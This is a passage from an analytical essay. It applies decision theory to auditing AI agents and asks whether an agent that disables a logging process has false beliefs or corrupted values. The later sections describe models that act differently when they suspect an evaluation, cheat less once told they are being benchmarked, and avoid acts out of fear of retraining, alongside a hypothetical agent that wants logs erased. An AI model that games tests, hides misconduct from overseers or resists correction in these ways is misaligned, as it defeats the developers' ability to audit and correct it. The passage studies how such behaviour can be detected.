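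Probabilities become unique when desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, because any c other than 0 would then make some proposition's probability negative. Desirability must be unlimited in both directions, which an auditor would struggle to establish. Broome notes that an agent with such desirabilities cannot have a best or worst proposition, but that some agents with limited desirabilities don't have one either. He finds Jeffrey's own criterion for unlimited preferences too opaque to be much help.

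An auditor can still learn something about likelihood from preferences. The transformation multiplies the probabilities of two equally desirable propositions by the same amount, which preserves their ratio. The test behind the impartiality axiom can therefore show which is likelier. A proposition that the agent considers neither good nor bad news keeps the same probability. The ambiguity arises when the agent cares which of the two events happens, as it does with the backup. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* offers a more relaxed reading, in which the theory has imprecise probabilities built in. An auditor who accepted this could report the range 0.2 to 0.7 as it stands, but still wouldn't know whether the agent was overconfident.

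### Preferences as arrows

Abram Demski represents each proposition as an arrow on a plane, an idea he credits to Scott Garrabrant and an earlier observation by Vladimir Nesov. The arrow's horizontal coordinate is the proposition's probability, and its vertical coordinate is probability times desirability, so its slope is the desirability. If propositions A and B are mutually exclusive, placing their arrows end to end gives the arrow for "A or B".

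In the first description of the backup, success is the arrow (0.4, 0.6) and failure is (0.6, −0.6). The transformation slides the tip of each arrow sideways by half its height, giving (0.7, 0.6) and (0.3, −0.6). The success arrow still slopes upward and still ranks higher. An arrow with a slope of −2 would become vertical, giving it a probability of zero, so the example needs every desirability to be above −2. Other choices of the constants stretch or rotate the whole picture. Demski argues that an agent's preferences determine the arrangement of the arrows but not the axes, so they don't determine how much of that arrangement to call belief and how much to call value.

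Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* gives a geometrical account of when the axes are fixed. In terms of the arrows, a horizontal axis is acceptable if it gives every proposition a positive coordinate. Probability is unique when only one direction for that axis is acceptable.

If preferences do not single out one axis as belief, perhaps probability is partly a kind of value. Wei Dai explores this in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, which considers four things that the probability of a possible world might measure:

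- how confident one is that this world is the only real one
- how confident one is of being in it, if all possible worlds are real
- how real it is
- how much one cares about it, if all possible worlds are real

Dai leans towards the last. A probability held before seeing any evidence should express complete ignorance, but every way of assigning such probabilities seems to build in some arbitrary information, and arbitrariness is less troubling in values than in beliefs.

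One critic replied that people would then be free to care only about worlds where everything goes their way. Dai answered that people do not have such values, because they also care about what happens in less convenient worlds. The critic also pointed out that wishing for money has never made it appear in a bank account. On Dai's view, the 0.8 that the misinformed agent assigns to a fault would measure how much the agent cares about the possibility that the process is faulty, and calling it a mistake would be harder to justify. Dai's view assumes that all possible worlds are real, which an auditor need not accept. Preferences alone cannot settle the separate question of whether any fact makes one of two equivalent descriptions correct.

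### Replies to the vector picture

Once the zero and unit are fixed, Bolker's theorem leaves only the choice of c free. Cubing every desirability, for example, would preserve the ranking but break the averaging rule. Some readers of Demski's account thought it was only a mathematical trick. They argued that anyone can write a utility as a ratio of two quantities, call the denominator "probability", and observe that other ratios give the same ranking. This is a fair warning against reading too much into the label, but the theorem allows far fewer descriptions than the objection suggests.

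The transformation also creates strange correlations between acts and states. In the logging case, suppose the reference agent thinks it is equally likely to disable the process or leave it alone. With a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.05 and d = 1.35, its probabilities and desirabilities change as follows.

| | Probability, before → after | Desirability, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Disables a faulty process | 0.1 → 0.185 | +10 → +5.4 |
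| Disables a working process | 0.4 → 0.14 | −20 → −57.1 |
| Leaves a faulty process alone | 0.1 → 0.135 | 0 → 0 |
| Leaves a working process alone | 0.4 → 0.54 | 0 → 0 |

The agent still prefers to leave the process alone. But under the new description, it thinks there is a 57% chance of a fault if it disables the process and a 20% chance if it does not, as though its decision were a symptom of the fault. Demski found a similar correlation in an example about choosing between two paths, and accepted it as a counterintuitive consequence of Jeffrey's axioms.

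In this case every value of c except 0 creates such a correlation. An auditor who could assume that the agent does not treat its choice as evidence about the process could therefore rule out all those values. Savage's theory includes that assumption from the start. But it is an assumption about the agent's beliefs, and the auditor would need some reason other than the agent's preferences to make it.

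Another reply is that we don't need to extract beliefs from preferences. The physicist E. T. Jaynes derived the laws of probability from requirements on consistent reasoning, and brought in utilities only afterwards. On this approach, an agent's beliefs depend on how it reasons and learns from evidence. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, similarly calls it "wrong-headed" to reduce the laws of rational belief to those of rational desire. Joyce adds a separate ranking of propositions by likelihood, with its own axioms and a condition linking it to preference, and proves that the agent's probabilities are then unique.

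Even one such judgement helps in the backup case. If the auditor knows that the agent considers failure more likely than success, c must be below 1/6, which rules out the second description. This is the strongest of the three replies, but the auditor must then find out how the agent ranks likelihoods without inferring that ranking from its preferences.

### How the two ambiguities differ

With state-dependent utility, each state has its own multiplier, so outcomes within a state keep their proportions. In Jeffrey's theory, a single constant, c, controls all the multipliers, but each multiplier also depends on how desirable the proposition is, so proportions can change even within one state. In the backup example, desirabilities of +1 and +2 would become 0.67 and 1, making the second only one and a half times as good as the first. Savage could detect such a change by offering gambles with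 known odds, but Jeffrey's theory does not supply such gambles.

The two ambiguities also hide different pairs of agents. Jeffrey's theory can separate the misinformed agent from the reweighted agent, although Savage's acts cannot. Suppose each agent considers its four options equally likely, whatever the state of the process. Now compare two pieces of news:

- It has either disabled a faulty process or left a working one alone.
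- It has restarted a faulty process.

The first is worth 8 to both agents. The second is worth 6 to the misinformed agent and 24 to the reweighted agent, so only the reweighted agent prefers the second. Their choices among the four options would not reveal this difference, because an agent can choose to restart the process but cannot choose whether it is faulty unless it has some influence over the fault.

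## Which extra choices would separate beliefs from values

An auditor can control how likely the process is to be faulty. The auditor could build a sandbox in which a random number generator breaks the process in one run out of five, and let the agent read the generator's code. If the agent accepts that figure, its choice in the sandbox depends only on its values, whatever it believes about the original process.

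A test with a 20% chance of a fault separates the two agents. The misinformed agent's expected value for disabling the process falls from +4 to −14, the same as the reference agent's, so it leaves the process alone. The reweighted agent already put the chance at 20%, so its expected value stays at +4 and it disables the process.

### Stipulated probabilities

Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proved a theorem in 1983 that uses choices of this kind. According to Wakker's *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility* (1987), they recovered unique probabilities for an agent with state-dependent utilities by adding data on the preferences the agent would have under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved a similar theorem in their paper on dollars and yen. In their version, an auxiliary experiment determines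 both the state and the prize, and no prize needs to have a constant value.

*An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 2016) uses lotteries whose outcomes are pairs of a state and a prize. One lottery might give a 20% chance of "the process is faulty and the agent disables it" and an 80% chance of "the process is working and the agent restarts it". The theorem requires that the agent's preferences over acts and its preferences over these lotteries both satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that they agree with each other within each state.

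An auditor would use the two kinds of data in turn, first varying the stipulated probability until the agent switches. An agent with the developers' values switches at the break-even probability of 2/3, which shows that it gives losing a working log twice as much weight as removing a faulty process. The reweighted agent switches at 1/9, so it gives removing a faulty process eight times as much weight as losing a working log.

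The second step is to return to ordinary choices, in which the possible gain, weighted by its probability, counts twice as much as the possible loss for both agents. An agent that minds the loss twice as much as it likes the gain must put the odds of a fault at 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. An agent that cares eight times as much about the gain as about the loss must put them at 1 to 4, a probability of 0.2.

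The same test can show why a state is null, meaning that the agent's ordinary choices never depend on what happens in that state. Suppose the null state is the one in which the process is working, and the auditor stipulates an 80% chance of it. If the agent starts to protect the log, it had been certain of a fault. If it still ignores the log, it doesn't care about the log. State-prize tickets can also show whether an agent would rather the process were faulty or working, because the auditor can change the chance of a fault while holding the agent's act fixed.

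This only works if the agent adopts the stipulated figure. If the misinformed agent only half trusts the generator and lowers its probability from 0.8 to 0.7, its expected value for disabling the process is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1, so it disables the process, just as the reweighted agent does. An agent that stops disabling the process therefore gives the auditor better evidence than one that continues. Continuing could mean either that the agent's values are corrupted or that it didn't fully believe the auditor. Showing the agent a health check would be a different test, because evidence changes a prior probability without replacing it.

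The agent must also value outcomes in the sandbox as it does elsewhere. The theorem requires preferences to agree within each state, which allows a partial check. If the agent treats disabling a working process as ten times as bad as restarting it when on the real machine, it should do the same in the sandbox. But an agent that took every loss four times as seriously in the sandbox would also pass.

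Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, finds such methods cumbersome because they rely on hypothetical choices. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli argues that any complete solution must use preferences that extend beyond choices. No one can arrange for Mr Smith's wife to have an operation with a specified chance of success to see how he bets, but an auditor can do something close to this with a software agent by building the specified situation and running the agent in it. None of these papers studies AI agents, but AI agents may be easier to study than people in this respect.

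### Letting the agent influence the state

In 1961, Drèze proposed a remedy that uses only actual choices, provided the agent has some control over the state. Suppose the process will be inspected tomorrow, and the agent can first run a free maintenance script that halves the chance of a fault. The misinformed agent thinks the script would cut that chance from 0.8 to 0.4, while the reweighted agent thinks it would cut it from 0.2 to 0.1. Neither agent otherwise cares which state occurs.

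Each agent now has two tasks to choose from. A small repair is worth 2.5 on the developers' scale if the process is faulty and nothing if it is working. Archiving the log is worth 5 if the process is working and nothing if it is faulty.

| | Misinformed agent | Reweighted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Repair, without maintenance | 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| Archive, without maintenance | 0.2 × 5 = 1 | 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 |
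| Archive, with maintenance | 0.6 × 5 = 3 | 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125 |

Without the script, both agents choose the repair. When the script is available, the misinformed agent runs it and archives the log, because it thinks the script can triple the chance that the process works. The reweighted agent thinks the process will probably work anyway, so it expects the script to make little difference and still chooses the repair.

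This works because, when the agent's probabilities depend on the act, the cancelling factor has to be the same for every act. Dividing the misinformed agent's probabilities, (0.8, 0.2), by the factor's values, 4 and ¼, gives the reweighted agent's, (0.2, 0.8). But dividing the probabilities after maintenance, (0.4, 0.6), by the same values gives 0.1 and 2.4, which cannot be probabilities because they add up to 2.5.

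Baccelli gives a general condition in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*. If an agent's acts involve at least as many linearly independent lists of probabilities as there are states, no rescaling works for all the lists. Lists are linearly independent if none is a weighted sum of the others. His example has three states and three lists.

| | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
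| List 1 | 1/6 → 1/3 | 1/3 → 1/3 | 1/2 → 1/3 |
| List 2 | 1/8 → 1/4 | 1/2 → 1/2 | 3/8 → 1/4 |
| List 3 | 1/12 → 1/6 | 2/3 → 2/3 | 1/4 → 1/6 |

The figures after the arrows are an alternative set of beliefs that fits the same choices. In every list, the alternative multiplies the probability of the first state by 2, the second by 1 and the third by 2/3. This is possible because list 2 is the average of lists 1 and 3, so it adds no constraint. If lists 2 and 3 are instead (5/8, 1/8, 1/4) and (3/10, 1/10, 3/5), the three lists are independent and no such alternative exists. Even the dependent lists rule out some beliefs. For example, the first state's probability could not change from 1/6 to 1/4 in list 1 and from 1/8 to 1/2 in list 2, because the same factor must apply in both lists.

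Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, gives a counterexample to Baccelli's proposition. An agent gives two states equal probability when it evaluates any act except one that yields nothing in either state. For that act, it uses the probabilities 1 and 0. The two lists of probabilities are independent, but the second never affects a choice, because the act is worth zero whatever the probabilities are. The agent therefore chooses like an ordinary expected-utility agent, and its beliefs remain unidentified.

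This example violates Baccelli's assumption that every probability is above zero, but using 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0 would make the same point. In his proof, he considers only alternatives that rescale the list attached to each act, so he misses an alternative that substitutes a different list where the list makes no difference. The condition is reliable only if the independent lists affect the agent's choices.

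Mononen also gives a counterexample to Drèze's 1987 theorem. The agent can lower the probability of one state from ½ to zero, but whatever it is offered, it is never worse off in that state than in the other. It therefore always keeps the probability at ½, and an observer learns nothing from its power to change it. The same would happen if the logging agent disliked faults so much that it always ran the maintenance script. An auditor would have to offer it a large enough reward in the faulty state to make it skip the script.

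Baccelli assumes that exerting influence reduces the agent's payoff by the same amount however the agent uses it, or not at all, and calls this a major restriction. If running the script reduced the misinformed agent's payoff by more than 1 unit, archiving would be worth less than 2, and the agent would choose the repair, just as the reweighted agent does. An auditor who ignored this reduction would wrongly attribute the choice to a difference in values. In a separate paper, Baccelli (2019) concludes that influence is not in general enough to identify beliefs. He also finds that influence can be consistent with Savage's framework, so an auditor can't count on violations of its axioms to detect it.

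Coding agents have plenty of influence, since they can run tests, install patches and restart services. An auditor could set up a sandbox where these actions use no resources, or at least equal amounts. However, the method can't reveal beliefs about a state that is already settled, such as whether the process was faulty when the agent disabled it last week. It also needs at least as many distinct patterns of influence as there are states, which may be hard to arrange outside a simple test.

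### Bets on a proxy

Economists often measure people's beliefs with a *scoring rule*, which pays a person according to how accurate their stated probability turns out to be. As with bets, an agent that values the payment more in one state will overstate that state's probability. Suppose the payments matter to the reweighted agent in the same proportions as its other gains, so that a unit is worth 4 if the process is faulty and ¼ if it is working. The agent believes the odds of a fault are 1 to 4, but the payment is worth sixteen times as much to it if there is one. Its best report is therefore odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8, which is also what the misinformed agent reports.

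Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, adds one choice to such a report. The method needs something that the investigator can do to make one state more likely, though the investigator need not know by how much. For the logging process, this might be sending it malformed input, which makes a fault more likely. The auditor first gets a report using a scoring rule that pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. The agent then chooses between two coin tosses:

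- **Together.** On heads, the agent gets the prize and the auditor sends the malformed input. On tails, neither happens.
- **Apart.** On heads, the agent gets the prize. On tails, the auditor sends the malformed input.

Suppose the reweighted agent thinks the input would raise the chance of a fault from 0.2 to 0.3. The prize is then worth 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × ¼ = 1.375 to the agent with the input and 1 without it, so the agent prefers to have the prize and the input together. The misinformed agent values the prize equally in both states, so it is indifferent between the two tosses.

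If the agent chooses "together", its reported probability of a fault was higher than its real one. If it chooses "apart", the reported probability was lower, and if it is indifferent, the report was accurate. The method doesn't measure how far the report was off, but in this case the direction of the error is enough to distinguish the agents. Indifference is hard for an auditor to recognise, because a model with no preference might still favour whichever option comes first. The auditor would have to swap the order and repeat the choice many times.

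*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) recovers the probability itself. The investigator introduces a second uncertain matter, the *proxy*, and observes how the agent bets on it assuming a particular state holds. An across-state weight multiplies everything the agent could win in that state by the same factor, so it can't distort these bets.

Suppose an auditor tosses a fair coin to decide whether the maintenance script runs, and doesn't tell the agent the result. The proxy is whether the script ran. The auditor asks the agent for the probability that the script ran if the process turns out to be faulty, and the probability that it ran if the process turns out to be working. The auditor pays the agent for the accuracy of whichever answer applies.

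| | Misinformed agent | Reweighted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the script ran, if the process is faulty | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Probability that the script ran, if the process is working | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Implied probability of a fault, allowing for the coin | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Implied probability of a fault if the script did not run | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The third row comes from the coin. The two conditional probabilities must average to ½ when the agent weights them by its probabilities for the two states. Only the misinformed agent meets this condition, since 0.6 × ⅓ + 0.4 × ¾ = ½. The last row follows from this. The misinformed agent assigns probability 0.6 × ⅔ = 0.4 to the process being faulty and the script not running. Dividing by the ½ chance that the script did not run gives 0.8, its original belief.

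Tsakas's example shows how large the correction can be. A man is paralysed, and his wife values money more if he recovers. She is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money were worth the same to her either way, this would imply that she gives recovery a probability of 0.9. Suppose he enters a trial with an even chance of getting a new drug. She gives a probability of 0.8 that he got the drug if he recovers and 0.4 if he does not. These answers imply that she gives recovery without the drug a probability of only 0.1. Her insurance choice then implies that money is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers.

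The 2025 paper lists four conditions for a proxy. For the coin and the maintenance script, they are:

- Once the agent knows the state of the process, it doesn't care whether the script ran.
- Some result leaves its original belief unchanged. Here, this is that the script did not run.
- It accepts that the chance of the script running is ½.
- Its answers for the two states differ. With more than two states, they must be linearly independent.

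Choices can confirm the last condition if the first one holds. They can't confirm any of the others, but they can sometimes refute them, as Tsakas (2023) notes in *Belief identification by proxy*, an earlier version of the paper. Tsakas compares a proxy to an instrumental variable in econometrics, which also replaces a doubtful assumption about the quantity of interest with a more plausible one about something chosen for the purpose. The agent has to accept a stated probability for the coin, but it can keep its opinion about the process. If the agent is strongly convinced that there is a fault, this makes the method easier to defend than stipulating the chance of one.

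Proxies also work for states that are already settled. An investigator can collect predictions from several experts, mix them with random ones and draw one. The agent learns the drawn prediction and the probability that it came from an expert. The proxy is whether it did, and if the prediction is random, the agent has no reason to change its original belief. An auditor could do the same with diagnostic tools for the logging process. Tsakas also suggests using a characteristic whose frequency is common knowledge, such as a gene that half of all men carry.

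With a proxy, small errors in an agent's arithmetic can cause large errors in the belief that the auditor infers. If the reweighted agent answered 0.55 instead of 0.53 to the second question, the auditor would infer a belief of 0.31 instead of 0.20. A model that reasons badly about conditional probabilities could therefore appear to have a false belief about the process. The 2022 paper suggests estimating an agent's updating errors from other data and correcting for them. The auditor also needs a prize that the agent wants, because otherwise the answers are only verbal reports, whose reliability is a separate question.

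*Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019) shows that an investigator can identify an agent's beliefs and state-dependent utilities from how often the agent makes each choice after receiving information. Two sources of information are enough if one is strictly more informative than the other. One source is enough if the investigator knows how its signals depend on the state. Tsakas objects that the method needs many independent observations, which nobody can get for a single event such as an election. This matters less for software, because an auditor can run the same model thousands of times.

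A misinformed agent raises a bigger problem. According to Tsakas, Lu uses the frequencies of observed choices to approximate the probabilities the agent assigns to the signals. If an agent expects signs of a fault in most runs but finds them in only a few, those frequencies would reflect the real fault rate. The auditor might then conclude that the agent's beliefs are accurate and blame its values.

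### Agents without a single probability

Some agents do not maximise expected utility, and their choices can reveal more. An *ambiguity-averse* agent dislikes options whose odds are unclear. In one standard model, *maxmin expected utility*, the agent has a range of probabilities and judges each act by its lowest expected utility across that range.

Suppose an agent with the developers' values thinks the chance of a fault is between 0.1 and 0.4. It uses 0.1 to evaluate options that are better in the faulty state and 0.4 to evaluate options that are better in the working state. Baccelli points out that its probabilities depend on the act, as they do for an agent with influence, although this agent has none. This is why he thinks influence is not necessary.

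The shift from one probability to the other is visible in the agent's choices. When the faulty state has the better outcome, the agent would give up 9 units in the faulty state to gain 1 in the working state, since 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. It would give up 1.5 units for the same gain when the working state has the better outcome, since 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. This exchange rate jumps at the point where the two outcomes are equally good.

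An agent with the same range of probabilities but the reweighted agent's values would have its jump in a different place. Its multipliers make an outcome worth 1 to the developers in the faulty state as good to it as one worth 16 in the working state. The position of the jump therefore shows how the agent compares outcomes across states, which an expected-utility agent's choices never show. Once the auditor knows how the agent makes this comparison, the exchange rates on either side of the jump give the range of probabilities. If an agent also prefers one state for its own sake, the jump moves, and the auditor needs to find more than one jump to work out the scale.

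Mononen proves a general version of this for a family of models that includes maxmin expected utility. The theorem requires *full-dimensional uncertainty*, which means the agent must be unsure of the relative likelihood of any two states that matter to it. Its choices then determine its range of probabilities and its utilities, except for the utilities' common zero and unit. In a broader family, choices determine the range of probabilities and the differences between utilities within each state, but not whether an outcome in one state is as good as an outcome in another. If the agent is certain of an event's probability, its choices again can't separate probabilities from utilities between that event and its opposite. Mononen calls the failure of identification under expected utility a "knife-edge case".

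Hill's (2019) model separates imprecise beliefs from imprecise and state-dependent tastes. According to Mononen, it assumes that the best and worst acts each have constant utility across states. An auditor using the model would have to justify that assumption.

Even a successful test would give the auditor a range of probabilities, rather than a single number, to compare with the reference agent's 0.2. A range of 0.1 to 0.4 might mean that the agent's evidence is vague, or that it thinks 0.2 is about right and is being careful. Baccelli warns that ranges inferred from choices seem to mix beliefs with attitudes such as aversion to uncertainty. A range of 0.6 to 0.9 would be more suspicious, but the auditor would still need to know how much of it came from caution.

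In practice, language models also don't always make the same choice when an auditor repeats a question, and this randomness would make the jump harder to detect. An agent may also depart from expected utility because it is inconsistent, and then its choices would not fit Mononen's models. If developers train agents to be more consistent expected-utility maximisers, this source of evidence will disappear.

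### What each method assumes

| Method | What the auditor observes | What it can recover | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipulated probability | Choices when the auditor sets the chance of each state | Beliefs and values | The agent adopts the figure and keeps its usual values |
| Influence over the state | Choices when the agent can change the chance of each state | Beliefs and values | Influence varies with the act, and its cost does not |
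| Misreporting test | One scored report and one choice between coin tosses | Whether the report is too high or too low | The auditor can make one state more likely |
| Proxy | Scored reports about the proxy, one for each state | Beliefs, and then values from ordinary choices | The agent has no stake in the proxy once it knows the state, and accepts its stated probability |
| Lu's method | Frequencies of choices under one or two sources of information | Beliefs and values | Frequencies match the agent's own expectations |
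| Ambiguity aversion | Where the agent's exchange rate between states jumps | A range of probabilities, and values | The agent is unsure about the relative likelihood of all the states |

For a software agent, it is probably best to start by stipulating the probability, because that takes only a sandbox and a random number generator. If the agent keeps disabling the process, the auditor can use a proxy to check whether the agent did so because it didn't trust the generator. The two methods fail for different reasons, so agreement between them would be better evidence than either alone.

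Baccelli points out that solutions to the problem, including Drèze's and Karni and Schmeidler's, must assume that any dependence of utility on the state is the same for every act. Otherwise each act could have its own multipliers, and the original ambiguity would return for every act separately. Economists usually leave this assumption unstated. Baccelli thinks it is weaker than assuming that utility never depends on the state, but of a similar kind, so he regards his own solution as only partial. He also doubts that utilities that violate it have any clear interpretation.

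Such utilities are easier to imagine for an AI agent. Suppose an agent correctly puts the chance of a fault at 0.2. It has the reweighted agent's values on a real machine, but the developers' values whenever its options involve an auditor's random number generator. In the sandbox it gets −14 and leaves the process alone, so the auditor concludes that it has good values and a false belief. The auditor then gives the agent accurate information about the real process. The agent already had this information, so it disables the process again.

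## Testing an agent by showing it the facts

Correcting an agent's beliefs does not always reveal whether its beliefs or its values were corrupted. If an agent disables the logging process because it thinks the process is faulty, good evidence that the process works should make it stop. The same evidence would also stop the reweighted agent, which already had accurate beliefs but cares too little about losing a working log.

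### Why evidence moves both agents together

Suppose the auditor shows each agent a clean health report. A working process produces a clean report with probability 0.8 and a faulty process does so with probability 0.4, and both agents know this. By Bayes' rule, each agent multiplies its odds of a fault by 0.4 / 0.8, which halves them.

| | Misinformed agent | Reweighted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a fault before the report | 4 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
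| Odds of a fault after it | 2 to 1 | 1 to 8 |
| Value of disabling before the report | +4 | +4 |
| Value of disabling after it | ⅔ × 10 − ⅓ × 20 = 0 | 1/9 × 40 − 8/9 × 5 = 0 |

Both agents become exactly indifferent. A slightly more reliable report would stop both of them, and a slightly less reliable one would stop neither.

This holds for any evidence and any number of states. Let one agent have probabilities pᵢ and utilities uᵢ, and let the other have probabilities qᵢ and the rescaled utilities (pᵢ / qᵢ) · uᵢ. Let ℓᵢ be the probability of the evidence in state i. Before seeing the evidence, the first agent gives it a total probability of P = Σ pᵢℓᵢ and the second gives it Q = Σ qᵢℓᵢ. After updating, the second agent values an act f at

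Σ (qᵢℓᵢ / Q) · (pᵢ / qᵢ) · uᵢ(f) = (1 / Q) · Σ pᵢℓᵢ · uᵢ(f) = (P / Q) · Σ (pᵢℓᵢ / P) · uᵢ(f)

The last sum is the misinformed agent's updated value for the same act. The factor P / Q is positive and the same for every act, so the two agents still rank all acts alike. In the example, P / Q is 0.48 / 0.72, or two thirds. Restarting the process is now worth 3.33 to the misinformed agent and 2.22 to the reweighted agent, and both prefer it to the alternatives. The same argument applies to a second report, so the agents' rankings would still match.

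Watching whether an agent checks first doesn't help either. "Run the health check, and disable the process unless the report is clean" is itself an act with an outcome for each combination of state and report, so the same factors cancel. The agents do have different expectations about the report. The misinformed agent gives a clean report a 48% chance, and the reweighted agent gives it 72%. But a bet on the report would not reveal this difference if the value of the prize to the reweighted agent also depends on the state. Suppose the prize is worth 4 to that agent when the process is faulty and ¼ when it is working. A bet on a clean report is then worth 0.08 × 4 + 0.64 × ¼ = 0.48 to it, the same as to the misinformed agent, which values the prize at 1 in both states.

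*Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) bases a theory of state-dependent utility on the preferences an agent would have if it learned that the true state lay in a smaller set of states. It links these conditional preferences by Bayesian updating and represents them with one probability function and one state-dependent utility. However, the rescaling doesn't change any of these conditional preferences.

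Stipulating the probability, as in the earlier sandbox, avoids the problem. The proof assumes that both agents interpret the evidence the same way, that they update correctly, and that learning something doesn't change their values. Real agents may violate any of these assumptions.

### When the facts do expose a value

Some corrupted values persist even after an agent learns the facts. A third agent, the *log-averse agent*, correctly puts the chance of a fault at 0.2 but values disabling a working process at +5, perhaps because it would rather leave no record. The auditor now convinces each agent that the process works.

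| | Values for disabling (faulty / working) | Before | Once sure that the process works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformed agent | +10 / −20 | +4, disables it | −20, leaves it alone |
| Reweighted agent | +40 / −5 | +4, disables it | −5, leaves it alone |
| Log-averse agent | +10 / +5 | +6, disables it | +5, disables it |

Once an agent is certain of the state, its choice depends only on how it ranks the actions in that state. An agent with the developers' values ranks leaving a working process alone above disabling it, whatever it used to believe. So a corrupted belief over the same states can mimic a corrupted value only if the corrupted value leaves the ranking of actions within each state unchanged. The log-averse agent reverses one of these rankings, so the test can detect its corrupted value.

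For corrupted values to mimic corrupted beliefs, they must preserve the proportions between the developers' values within each state, not just the rankings. Suppose an agent can disable the process, restart it or leave it alone. It puts the chance of a fault at 0.2 and shares the developers' values, except that it values losing a working log at −2.2 instead of −20. It passes the test in both states, disabling a process it knows to be faulty and leaving a working one alone, as the developers would want. An auditor who tested it only under certainty would therefore miss the corrupted value. When the agent is unsure, it values disabling at +0.24 and restarting at −0.4, so it prefers disabling the process to leaving it alone, and leaving it alone to restarting it. No belief would give an agent with the developers' values that order, because any chance of a fault high enough to justify disabling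 the process also justifies restarting it.

The test also has to cover each possible state of the process. An agent that wanted faulty processes to stay broken would behave perfectly when told that the process works, and would reveal that goal only when told that it doesn't.

The test therefore identifies the fault only if the agent keeps disabling a process it knows is working, which shows that it has a corrupted value. If the agent stops, it might have had either a corrupted belief or a corrupted value, and an auditor who concludes that it only needed better information could be sending the reweighted agent back to work.

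### Doubting the report

That test depends on the agent being certain of the facts, but an auditor can usually only give it a report. The agent then has to consider whether the report is true, so "faulty" and "working" no longer describe the situation in enough detail.

Suppose an agent with exactly the developers' values reads a report that the process works, but assigns a probability of 0.7 to the report being false and the process being faulty. For this agent, disabling the process has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1. If its only alternative is to leave the process alone, the agent disables the process, as the log-averse agent does. The auditor may therefore mistake disbelief for corrupted values, as with a stipulated probability.

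How strange this belief is depends on the agent's prior. The misinformed agent, with its prior of 0.8, reaches 0.7 if it thinks a faulty process is a little over half as likely as a working one to produce the report, which is ordinary scepticism about a weak test. To reach 0.7 from a prior of 0.2, an agent would have to think a faulty process was more than nine times as likely as a working one to produce the report, as if someone were covering up the fault. But a sensible agent should have some distrust, since attackers also send agents false reports.

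Giving the agents more options can help distinguish them. If the agent at 0.7 can also restart the process, it prefers restarting, at +3.6, to disabling. If the log-averse agent shares the developers' view of restarts, it counts restarting a working process as a loss of 2 and still disables the process. Offering the earlier script, which disables the process only if it is working, would also distinguish the two agents, provided they trust the script.

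Someone defending the log-averse agent's values can answer each of these by attributing a more specific belief to the agent. Perhaps it thinks the script has its two cases reversed, or that someone has already copied the log, so that disabling the process does no harm while a restart would corrupt the copy. Without a limit on what the agent might believe, some belief will excuse any act. These excuses become more contrived as options are added, and at some point an auditor may reasonably prefer the simpler explanation that the agent wants the log gone. But the auditor would then be relying on a judgement about which beliefs are plausible for this agent, and that judgement doesn't come from the agent's choices.

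### Believing that it is a test

One finer state is realistic for AI agents. Auditors often put models in artificial situations, and a model may suspect that it is in one. This *test awareness* is a belief, and it can make a model's values look better or worse than they are.

Suppose an agent with the developers' values accepts that the process works but thinks it may be in a security exercise, where nobody needs the log and disabling the process completes the task. The developers would value completing the exercise at +5. The agent disables the process if it gives the exercise a probability above 0.8. Now suppose the log-averse agent suspects that developers are watching its behaviour and will retrain it if it disables the process. It values being retrained at −20, and leaves the process running if it gives this suspicion a probability above 0.2. If each agent is 90% sure of its suspicion,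 the agent with the developers' values disables the process, for an expected value of +2.5, and the log-averse agent leaves it running, because disabling it has an expected value of −17.5.

The UK government's AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of episodes in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of the findings by the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, gives this figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

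Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, though in this case the suspicion was correct. The figure means an auditor can no longer assume that a model treats a test as an ordinary situation. How much this matters depends on whether the model has the same suspicion when nobody is testing it. In AISI's earlier *Investigating models for misalignment*, researchers ran tasks from real coding sessions through a more realistic simulator, and Claude models could not reliably tell the results from the original sessions. When asked, however, the models could still distinguish alignment tests from harmless everyday work because the tasks themselves were different. This is hard to fix, since a test for sabotage has to include an opportunity for it.

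A more direct experiment is to tell the model that it is in a test and see what changes. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to the start of a task that tempted models to cheat, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative. The result suggests that Fable 5.2's choice depended on what it believed about the test, but it doesn't show why. The model may have wanted to avoid being caught, or it may have taken the line as a hint about what the user wanted.

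Anthropic has also looked inside its models to see whether believing they are being tested affects their choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewers found internal signs of test awareness that they could connect to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting neither the direction nor the size of the effect. An auditor needs both to work out how the model would have behaved if it had thought the situation was real.

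### Evidence that an agent explains away

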